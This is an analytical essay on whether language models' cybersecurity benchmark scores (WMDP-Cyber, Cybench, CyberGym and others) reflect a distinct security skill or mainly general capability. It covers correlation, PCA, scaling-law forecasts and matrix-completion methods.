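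They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks. These included MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects), two mathematics tests and several tests of common-sense reasoning, but none involved writing software or using tools. They standardised the scores on each benchmark, ran PCA and used each model's position on the first principal component as its capabilities score. That component captured 70.8% of the variance. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which are not trained as chat assistants, the first component captured 78.3%.

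They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no models tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only the order counts, so stretching the scale near the floor or ceiling, which changed Kearns's factors so much, has no effect on the rankings being compared.

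WMDP-Cyber scores correlated with general capability at −0.86 among chat models and −0.88 among base models. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored the benchmarks so that higher meant safer, and a model counts as safer on WMDP if it gets more questions wrong. For accuracy, the correlations are +0.86 and +0.88, so hazardous security knowledge rises with general capability. Among 26 models, a correlation of 0.86 means that a model's ranks on WMDP-Cyber accuracy and general capability typically differ by about four places.

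Many general benchmarks correlate no more strongly with the chat models' capabilities score than WMDP-Cyber does, at 0.86. The correlation is 0.83 for MMLU and only 0.62 for the harder of the two mathematics tests, even though both are part of the score and WMDP-Cyber is not. Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74, which leaves about a quarter of the variance in WMDP-Cyber ranks for security-specific knowledge and noise. This estimate is loose because the 95% interval around 0.86 would run from about 0.70 to 0.94 even if the 26 models were independent, and they are not, since eight are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

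The panel also covered an enormous range, from 0.5 billion parameters to 180 billion. WMDP-Cyber accuracy correlated with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model, at 0.86 as well. The result may largely reflect the fact that bigger models know more about everything. A narrower panel would give a lower correlation even if the underlying relationship were the same. If the spread of capability shrank to a fraction k of its original size and the errors around the trend stayed as large, an ordinary correlation r would become

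r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

Halving the spread would reduce the correlation from 0.86 to 0.64 and raise the unexplained share of variance from 26% to 58%. Leading models released in the same month span an even narrower range.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions, which found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Those 20 tended to be basic, so they may have strengthened the correlation between WMDP-Cyber scores and general capability. The correlation also holds only across models. Within a single model, developers can suppress one kind of knowledge and leave the rest. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), this reduced WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43% to 26% and MMLU accuracy by less than a point.

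In the same study, the vulnerability-exploitation part of CyberSecEval 2, a suite of security tests, was less closely correlated with the general score. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.50 among chat models and 0.38 among base models. Ren and colleagues do not make clear whether they reversed this part's scores, so the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Most of the suite's other parts measure how models respond to risky requests, which depends on safety training as well as skill.

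### Newer models and small panels

The models in *Safetywashing* date from early 2024 or before. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using the average of MMLU and GPQA as the capability measure. They studied agent safety and had no security-knowledge test, so their results do not update the WMDP-Cyber figure, but they show how unreliable correlations from small sets of models are. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model judged correctly correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models and at 0.16 across 20. The correlation between two safety scores went from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation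 of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

The choice of measure also affected the correlation with MMLU across the 20 models, which rose from 0.16 to 0.71 when the score included credit for catching unsafe records. Tests of what a model is inclined to do may barely correlate with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a model's LMArena rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers.

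Newer models also have less room to differ on WMDP-Cyber. Its top score on Concordia AI's monitoring platform rose from 68.9% to 88.0% within a year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises results up to the third quarter of 2025.

### Twenty-three security tasks on ten models

Few studies give many security-knowledge tests to the same models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page has five older models' answers to 5,483 questions, but five models are too few for a factor analysis. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute made the broadest comparison in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, running ten models on eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions.

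Four of the eight benchmarks consist almost entirely of knowledge questions. Others include analysis, such as rating the severity of a software flaw or naming the group behind an attack. No task requires a model to break into anything. The panel has two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with downloadable weights, and four models specialised in security.

Berriche and colleagues ran a PCA in which the first component explained 95.25% of the variance and was the only one to pass parallel analysis. They conclude that most of the tasks separate stronger from weaker models along a single axis.

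The layout of their matrix casts doubt on this. They describe 23 rows of tasks and ten columns of models, the reverse of the usual layout, and they standardise the columns. This removes each model's average score, so differences in overall strength disappear before the PCA begins. For example, if a strong model scores 90, 70 and 30 on three tasks and a weak one scores 70, 50 and 10, their columns are identical after standardisation and one component explains all the variance. That component shows which tasks are harder but not which model is better.

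The published scores fit this reading. With models as rows and tasks as columns, the first component explains only about 70% of the variance in the scores from the corrected test software. That is still well above the roughly 25% expected from random data of the same shape. With ten models, the analysis can also produce at most nine components, however many separate skills the tasks measure.

Even a component that explains 70% of the variance could be general capability, a security factor or a mixture of the two, because all the tests are security tasks. Separating them would require mathematics, science and coding scores for the same ten models. The correlations are also inflated, as they were for WMDP-Cyber, because the models range widely in strength, from specialists with 8 billion parameters to leading commercial systems.

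SecBench and CyberMetric, two multiple-choice tests, correlate at 0.97 in the corrected scores, and at 0.96 without the two weakest models. If each had a general loading of 0.86, similar to WMDP-Cyber's correlation with general capability, and they shared nothing else, they would correlate at 0.74. The higher observed correlation could come from shared security knowledge, or both tests could have general loadings near 0.98 in this panel.

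The correlation between another pair of tasks looks more like evidence of a narrow skill. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench each include a task in which models match a described flaw to its category in a standard list of software weaknesses. These two tasks correlate at 0.86 with each other, but at only 0.34 and 0.66 with SecBench. If they shared only what SecBench measures, they would correlate with each other at about 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.22. All these figures are very imprecise because they come from only ten models, and the two benchmarks share authors and may draw on similar material.

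### Scores that depend on the test software

Berriche and colleagues treat a benchmark as a pipeline that starts with the questions, goes through the prompt, model settings and answer extraction, and ends with the average score. They found 15 recurring kinds of failure in these pipelines, some of which changed a score by more than 80 points.

RedSage-Bench's official settings end a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before answering, so these settings cut it off before it reached an answer. Removing the limit and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allows five tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, which is below the minimum of the service that hosts GPT-5.4, so every request failed. The scoring script still gave the model a score of 0.3% for stray letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.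 Errors can also raise a model's score. On CTI-Bench's weakness-matching task, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable. Both were correct, and the official script ignored the other 998 and reported a score of 100%.

They then standardised the prompts, settings and scoring wherever the benchmarks' intent allowed. All ten models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The old and new rankings correlated at −0.47 on MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of MMLU, at 0.03 on SecEval, and at 0.42 to 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, but the shifts remained when the questions were resampled.

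Such errors can affect the same language model on many tests, unlike the random noise in a factor model. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks after the corrections. A factor analysis of the original scores would have counted part of its formatting problems as low capability.

Similar tasks can also rank the models differently. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both include a severity-rating task and an attacker-naming task. Berriche and colleagues compare the two benchmarks' rankings of ten models on each task using Kendall's τ-b. This is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, corrected for ties. The value was 0.29 for severity rating and 0.24 for attacker naming. Without ties, 0.29 would mean that 29 of the 45 model pairs were in the same order and 16 were in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings of ten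 models would give values with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so neither result is clearly different from zero.

Berriche and colleagues attribute the weak agreement largely to scoring rules, such as whether a model gets credit for naming a related hacking group. The choice of questions probably contributes too, because the two attacker-naming tasks have only 50 and 100 questions.

These unstable rankings are easier to reconcile with one dominant component if the 95.25% mostly reflects task difficulty. But even if the component does reflect model strength, it depends mainly on large gaps between models, while rankings can change when scores differ only slightly. Suppose four models score 40, 80, 81 and 82 on one test, and 40, 82, 81 and 80 on another. The scores correlate at 0.997, but Kendall's τ is zero because three of the six pairs have swapped. The real data also contain clusters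 of close scores. On SecBench, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 score 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, with overlapping error ranges.

### Where the security specialists rank

The table orders the ten models by their average standardised score across all 23 tasks, after the corrections. The last three columns give percentage scores on SecBench, CTI-Bench's weakness-matching task and an AthenaBench task about choosing defences against an attack.

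| Place | Model | Security specialist | SecBench | Weakness matching | Choosing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 89.7 | 75.4 | 59.6 |
| 2 | GPT-5.4 | – | 87.7 | 74.2 | 41.4 |
| 3 | Gemma-4 31B | – | 86.7 | 70.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3.6 35B | – | 89.1 | 71.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | Primus-Nemotron 70B | yes | 84.8 | 65.3 | 14.9 |
| 6 | RedSage-Qwen3 8B | yes | 80.2 | 75.7 | 23.7 |
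| 7 | Llama-3.3 70B | – | 82.1 | 63.1 | 10.9 |
| 8 | GPT-OSS 20B | – | 81.6 | 65.9 | 2.3 |
| 9 | Foundation-Sec 8B | yes | 70.9 | 69.4 | 24.8 |
| 10 | Primus-Merged 8B | yes | 66.3 | 67.5 | 8.4 |

The specialist models rank fifth, sixth, ninth and tenth, so specialisation does not make up for much weaker general capability. But three of the four are small, and RedSage-Qwen3 ranks above a general model almost nine times its size.

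The specialists have an advantage only on certain tasks. The three 8-billion-parameter specialists all score below Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS on SecBench, but above both on weakness matching. RedSage-Qwen3 has the highest score on that task, although its lead of 0.3 points over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is well within sampling error. Security-specific variance should produce residuals like these, and they reappear on AthenaBench, where RedSage-Qwen3 comes third on weakness matching.

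All four specialist models fell by three to seven places on MMLU-CS when Berriche and colleagues standardised the test, so some of their apparent strength in the original scores was an artefact. The original ranking partly reflected which models the old test software suited, which makes it unreliable evidence that security training improves security knowledge.

### From knowledge to hacking

A knowledge test can help predict hacking ability simply because both depend on general capability. For example, with loadings of 0.86 and 0.83 on a general factor, WMDP-Cyber and a CTF benchmark would correlate at 0.71 even if security knowledge didn't help models solve the CTF challenges. To show that the knowledge matters, researchers would need to find that adding WMDP-Cyber scores improves predictions that already use general benchmarks.

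*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that security knowledge does not imply the ability to attack or defend. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) found that the model's security knowledge had improved but its risk of carrying out real-world CTF attacks had not changed.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open models on both kinds of test. Llama 4 Maverick did best on WMDP-Cyber with 70.5%, and gpt-oss-120b did worst with 61.4%. But on Cybench, with ten attempts per puzzle, gpt-oss-120b solved the most puzzles, 11 of 40, and Maverick the fewest, 7. This is very little evidence, since it comes from only four models and a gap of four puzzles. Meta also tested the models on ten practice machines from the hacking site Hack The Box, giving them hints and counting the intermediate steps they completed. Maverick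 completed an average of 54% of the steps and gpt-oss-120b 42%, so this hands-on test agreed better with WMDP-Cyber than with Cybench.

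## Predicting hacking and vulnerability scores from general scores

Hands-on security tests are expensive and few models have been run on the same ones, so researchers seldom have enough scores to estimate a loading directly. They can instead check how well a model's mathematics, coding and knowledge scores predict its CTF score. The prediction should be close if the CTF benchmark mostly measures general capability.

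A loading of 0.90 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. If CTF scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical forecast error is 20 × √0.19 = 8.7 points. A loading of 0.98 reduces it to 4 points.

Forecasts for new models can also fail in a way that a loading doesn't show. If developers changed their training and every new model scored 20 points higher on CTFs than its general scores imply, the loading among the new models would stay the same, because all their scores would shift equally. But a forecast fitted to older models would be 20 points too low.

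### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or training compute. Researchers usually fit one by training several versions of a model at different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. Those models are now old, but later forecasts of hacking scores use the same method.

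The analysis started with the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. PCA reduced each model's eight scores to three numbers that captured about 97% of the variance. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, alone captured nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

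The next step links these components to compute. Within a family, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log(compute) + ν.

Each model family has its own slope θ and intercept ν. One developer may get more capability than another from the same compute, but both are measured on the same capability scale. Within each family, the line explained over 90% of the variance in the first component.

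The last step predicts the target benchmark from the three components:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. It is flat near both ends, so a gain in capability that takes one model from 5% to 10% would take another from 50% to 68%. This shape fits the late, steep rise in scores on hard security benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues tested the curve on tasks where other researchers had described ability as appearing suddenly in large models. Even when estimated mostly from weak models, the curve often predicted where stronger ones would start to succeed, and its predictions were much better than those based on training compute.

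They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. They fitted the curve to the bottom 90% of models on each and held out the rest, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though every model used for fitting scored at least 10 points lower than the held-out models. This is encouraging, but a test on one or two models could succeed partly by luck.

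HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a large weight in predicting both AgentBench and AgentBoard scores. General knowledge also mattered for AgentBench, and mathematics for AgentBoard. Neither is a security benchmark, but if CTF puzzles follow the same pattern, a forecast of hacking scores should give programming extra weight. That would be consistent with security benchmarks measuring general capability plus a coding or agent factor.

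### Forecasting Cybench

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Cybench. They compared six ways to forecast the best score of any model at a given date. Each method starts from either release date or training compute, then predicts the benchmark score either directly or by first predicting a measure of general capability.

They tried two measures of capability, PC-1 (the first principal component of a set of benchmark scores) and a model's Elo rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). A straight line predicts the capability measure from date or compute, and a sigmoid then converts that prediction into a benchmark score.

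Each of the six methods was fitted to older models and then used to predict the scores of newer ones, in a test covering 38 models and six general benchmarks. For predictions from release date, the typical error was 8.2 points through PC-1, 9.5 through Elo and 12.5 by the direct route. For predictions from compute, the errors were 10.5, 19.7 and 11.9 points, in the same order.

A separate test skipped the first step and predicted benchmark scores from a model's actual PC-1 (an error of 6.8 points), Elo (8.0), compute (10.2) or release date (14.6). General capability predicted scores much better than release date did, so these benchmarks don't merely rise together over time. But none of the six benchmarks involved agents or security.

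PC-1 was the most accurate measure, but many leading models lacked some of the benchmark scores it requires. Almost all had an Elo rating, so Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their agent forecasts.

The researchers ran 17 models on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software. Both tests used the same simple scaffold, which gave the model two command shells, a file editor and up to 50 messages. OpenAI's o1 has no Cybench score in their data and three other models have no Elo rating, so 13 models have both scores. The best of these on Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 8 of the 40 puzzles, so a forecast above 50% was a long extrapolation from a few solved puzzles.

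The low-elicitation forecasts use only scores from the simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecasts also use the best public results, which often came from scaffolds built for the benchmark or from extra computation at test time. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

### What happened

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months before the forecast date. Its 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified was the best result at the time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. It scored 89% on Cybench. Anthropic did not use the simple scaffold, so these results can test only the high-elicitation forecasts.

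| Benchmark | Best score with the simple scaffold | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Actual minus high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |
| Cybench | 20% | 55% | 66% | 89% | +23 points |

The Cybench miss is well above the 9.5-point backtest error, though some backtests covered only two months and this forecast covered about a year. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles that Zhang and colleagues collected. If Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, it would have scored 78%, still 12 points above the forecast. If another developer's model did better on Cybench, the true miss was larger.

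The high-elicitation forecast was also too late for Cybench. It put a score of 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 passed 90% in February. AI World describes Opus 4.6's score of about 100% as success within 30 tries, but *Section 3* lists it as a single-attempt success rate. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast date for 90% was March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Opus 4.6's February score of 80.8%, reported in Codesota's *Claude Opus 4.6*, is compatible with that interval.

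### Why Cybench beat its forecast

A security skill that general capability doesn't capture could explain the miss, but so could several other things.

The forecasts may have missed because Elo is a poor measure of capability. For example, GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher rating than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1274 against 1268) but solved only 2 Cybench puzzles, while Sonnet solved 6. If the forecast of Elo itself had been wrong, both benchmark forecasts should have missed in the same direction, because they used the same Elo trend.

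In the scores that Pimpale and colleagues published, Elo has a rank correlation of 0.86 with Cybench and 0.73 with SWE-bench Verified across the 13 models, so it predicted hacking scores at least as well as bug-fixing scores. The two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.89 with each other. If they shared only what Elo measures, the expected correlation would be 0.63 (0.86 × 0.73). The difference suggests that they also share a coding or agent skill, although an estimate from 13 models is imprecise and the shared scaffold may contribute.

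Using SWE-bench Verified instead of Elo as the predictor doesn't eliminate the error. A straight line fitted to the 13 models' scores, with both benchmarks' scores converted to log-odds (the inverse of the sigmoid), predicts 42% on Cybench for a model with 80.9% on SWE-bench. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B, the model weakest at coding, raises the prediction to 69%. Such extrapolations are therefore fragile, but both predictions are well below 89%.

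Better elicitation is a more plausible explanation. By early 2025, researchers had put far more effort into scaffolds for SWE-bench than for Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues give as the likely reason their two Cybench forecasts were so close. In log-odds, the high and low forecasts differ by 1.74 for SWE-bench but only 0.46 for Cybench. If better elicitation had also added 1.74 to the low Cybench forecast, the result would have been 87%, almost exactly what Opus 4.5 scored.

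But Anthropic doesn't seem to have used heavy elicitation in its test. According to *Section 3*, the models had extended thinking turned off, although they could use a tool for writing out their reasoning, and the scores count single attempts. Scaffolds also seem to matter less than models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks with two scaffolds each. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the models' effects spanned 45 points and the scaffolds' effects only 9. A gain of 9 points would have closed less than half of the Cybench gap.

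Changes in training could explain more of the error in the Cybench forecast. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from models that predate training for long reasoning. But only the Cybench forecast was too low, so such training would explain the error only if it helped more with CTF puzzles than with bug fixing. The early evidence is mixed. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o1-mini solved one more puzzle than GPT-4o despite a lower SWE-bench score, but in the original Cybench tests o1-preview solved fewer than GPT-4o. Training for agent work may also matter. Anthropic reported a large gain on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which beat even the company's Opus 4 and 4.1 models.

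The comparison between the two benchmarks may also be misleading, because the forecasts assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If flawed tasks limit SWE-bench Verified to 90%, Opus 4.5 would have solved 90% of the solvable tasks, slightly more than the forecast of 87%. Both forecasts would then have been too low, though Cybench's still by much more. Opus 4.6 scored the same as Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but rose from 89% to 100% on Cybench and from 51% to 67% on *CyberGym*. Either a SWE-bench ceiling or faster progress in security would produce this pattern.

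Training on security tasks, or on published solutions to the Cybench puzzles, could also have raised the scores, so the prediction error on Cybench is weak evidence for a separate security skill. It is better evidence that the relationship between general scores and hacking scores can shift by 10 or 20 points within about a year, whatever the cause.

### Filling in a sparse score matrix

Forecasts like these are hard to check because they concern only a few leading models. Matrix completion is easier to test because a researcher can hide some known scores in a large score matrix, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the real values.

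Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, CyberGym among them. Only 23.3% of the cells contain a score. Their method, BenchPress, first converts percentages to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and then standardises each column. It predicts each cell as

average level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

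The model offset is how far the model's scores are above or below average overall, and the benchmark offset is the equivalent for the benchmark. The other two terms, u₁v₁ and u₂v₂, adjust the prediction for a particular pairing of model and benchmark. The method is called "rank 2" because each model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂. BenchPress chooses the values that best fit the known scores, with a penalty for large values, and then converts the predictions back to percentages.

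Suppose a model is 0.8 standard deviations above average overall, and the average level and CyberGym's offset are both zero. An average model scores 50% on CyberGym, where one standard deviation is 0.8 in log-odds. The offsets alone predict log-odds of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 65%. If the model has u = (0.5, −0.6) and CyberGym has v = (0.2, −0.5), the products add 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 standard deviations. The prediction becomes 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 in log-odds, or 72%. In this invented case, the model's overall strength raises the prediction by 15 points and its particular profile adds another 7.

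Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at a time and used BenchPress to predict them. Its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 8 when using only each model's average strength and about 10 when using each benchmark's average. Knowing a model's average strength therefore helps somewhat, but knowing its profile across benchmarks helps considerably more. On an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

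Two dimensions gave the best predictions, and adding more made them worse, but models may still have more than two distinct skills. With so many empty cells, a method can learn only patterns that recur across many benchmarks. Accounting for a skill that affects CyberGym and few other benchmarks would add almost nothing to overall accuracy, so a two-dimensional fit could easily miss it.

### The CyberGym column

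Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not give a separate error in their text for CyberGym, or for coding or agent benchmarks as groups. They also do not state how many models have a CyberGym score, though their filter required at least eight per benchmark and the average benchmark has about 20. The 4.6-point median error therefore shows little about security. If CyberGym has 20 of the 2,604 scores, it supplies less than 1% of the predictions, and errors of 20 points there would hardly change the overall median.

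The same caution applies to their finding that five benchmarks can predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The five cover graduate-level science, very hard academic questions, competitive programming, general knowledge and abstract puzzles, and none involves security. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same matrix they used for testing, and counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. The result shows that public scores overlap a great deal, but CyberGym could still be an exception.

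Individual predictions are also much less certain than the median error suggests. The intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time were typically about 27 points wide. The 80% intervals were about 32 points wide when only five models' scores on a benchmark were known, compared with 23 points when twenty were known. A 10-point difference between a model's actual and predicted security scores would therefore be hard to notice on a benchmark with few known scores.

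A given error also matters more when scores are less spread out. If errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. That would leave 12% of the variance unexplained on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The CyberGym scores of four Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, range from 51% to 83% with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the same error would leave 27% of their variance unexplained.

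The first of the matrix's two main dimensions is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it, and CyberGym's weight is not among the five lowest. But as in Epoch AI's analysis, the weights depend partly on filled-in values, which make up more than three-quarters of this matrix, so they can't show how much of what CyberGym measures is separate from general capability.

CyberGym is at one end of the second dimension, with two tests of web research and two mathematics competitions from 2026. The other end includes three coding benchmarks and a long-context test. CyberGym requires a model to read source code and write an input that triggers a known flaw, but if it mainly measured coding, we would expect it to be closer to the coding benchmarks.

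The age of the benchmarks might explain part of this. Several of the coding tests are older, and developers report different benchmarks for older and newer models, so a dimension that separates the two groups could reflect which models have scores as well as which skills those models have. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite work that links this second dimension to how much a model has trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. The dimension doesn't match the second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which had agent tasks and hard mathematics at opposite ends.

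Correlations with similar benchmarks can also be misleading. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97, but some pairs had only five models in common. With so few models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 4% chance of a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, so a search through 131 unrelated candidates would turn up about five. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about this themselves, citing a test of professional work and a test of web search that correlate at 0.99 across five leading models.

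They also removed every other benchmark in a target's category before predicting its score, and found no significant change in error. The same result for security would suggest that other security benchmarks add little to a prediction made from general scores, but the experiment didn't test this. CyberGym was in the broad category of agent tasks, so the benchmarks removed for it covered office work and web research rather than hacking.

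### Redundancy among agent benchmarks

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem of empty cells by running every benchmark themselves. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on all 54 benchmarks, using two scaffolds for each model, so their score matrix has 16 rows. CyberGym is one of the columns. PCA again showed a single dominant factor, with one additional direction that appeared when they included the different scaffolds.

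They then looked for benchmarks that the others make redundant. They added benchmarks to a list one at a time until every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one on the list, which took twelve benchmarks. This is a loose definition of redundancy, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance in ranks unexplained. A security benchmark could meet it and still measure much that the general factor misses. The 16 rows also represent only eight independent models, each counted twice.

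Difficulty did not determine which benchmarks were redundant. BigCodeBench is hard, but its scores can largely be predicted from other benchmarks. Scores on a test of financial analysis and a test of biology research were hard to predict, which Shi and colleagues attribute to specialised skills. These examples show that model rankings in a specialised field can differ from the general ranking even when one factor dominates, but they don't establish whether this happens in security.

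For 52 of the benchmarks, Shi and colleagues checked how well three representative tasks could reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The average rank correlation was 0.92. It was 0.99 for WideSearch, a web-research test, but only 0.75 for CyberGym. They attribute the difference to the variety of tasks within CyberGym.

If CyberGym's tasks draw on different skills, its total score might average over them and follow general capability closely, even though success on individual tasks does not. Noise could also have lowered the 0.75, since each combination attempted each task only three times. The 0.75 is therefore a reason to be wary of small CyberGym subsets, but it does not imply a low loading for the full benchmark.

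### Models unlike the ones used for fitting

Prediction methods estimate missing scores among similar models more reliably than they extrapolate to better ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2025 paper by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, who found that benchmark predictions are reliable only for models that perform similarly to those used to fit the prediction method.

BenchPress has the same weakness. Its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models most similar to the target model, meaning those whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more. They also predicted scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores each. Errors were significantly larger when they trained on the oldest third of models than when they trained on the middle third.

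In a test closer to real use, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, each from models released before it and some of its own known scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten, though these figures count the known scores as perfect predictions. A few results from the new model thus corrected much of the error, but they did not test whether scores on general benchmarks would correct predictions of security scores.

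Zeng and Papailiopoulos also applied observational scaling laws to their matrix. The better of two versions had a median error of 5.9 points, against 4.6 for BenchPress, but observational scaling laws need scores on the same benchmarks for every model, and the matrix is missing many scores. They consider this approach the better tool for predicting a strong model's scores from those of weaker models alone. That case matters more for security, because developers most want to know whether their next model will be able to do something no earlier model could.

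Such forecasts assume that the relationship between general capability and hacking skill in earlier models will hold for the next one. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic did not train specifically for cyber tasks, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on many evaluations, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 also comes close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but is well behind at turning them into working exploits. A forecast from general scores alone would have predicted much closer exploit scores for the two models.

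## Single-number indices for general and for cyber capability

Matrix completion estimates the scores a model is missing, while a capability index reduces all of a model's scores to one number. Epoch AI publishes one index for general capability and another for cybersecurity. Subtracting the general index from the cybersecurity index could help identify models that hack better than their general capability implies, but the difference is hard to interpret, mainly because of how Epoch AI puts the two indices on the same scale.

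### How overlapping models link benchmarks

The general index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Their formula for a score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in observational scaling laws. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The software searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It uses no information about release dates or training compute.

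Two models can get comparable values of C even if they were tested on entirely different benchmarks. The scores below, from Epoch AI, cover school word problems (GSM8K), a mock version of a competition for strong high-school students (Mock AIME), and very hard problems written by mathematicians (FrontierMath).

| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
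| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 91% | 27% |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but they can be compared through GPT-4o mini, which shares a test with each. Suppose for simplicity that every slope is 1, and set the difficulty of GSM8K to zero. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its GSM8K score, which is 0.85 for Llama 2-70B (70%) and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini (91%). GPT-4o mini scores 7% on the Mock AIME, or −2.59 in log-odds, so the Mock AIME's difficulty is 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90. GPT-5 scores 91% on the same test, so its capability is 4.90 + 2.31 = 7.21. It scores 27% on FrontierMath, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 8.2.

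In the real fit, the slopes differ and many models have scores on both benchmarks in each pair. Epoch AI's values for these three models were 117, 126 and 150, so the second gap is again much larger than the first.

The chain works only if one kind of capability drives all the scores. If GPT-4o mini were unusually bad at competition problems, the Mock AIME would look harder than it is, and GPT-5 would look more capable than it is. Such errors partly cancel out when dozens of models have taken both tests. They are a bigger problem for security benchmarks that only one company runs on its own models.

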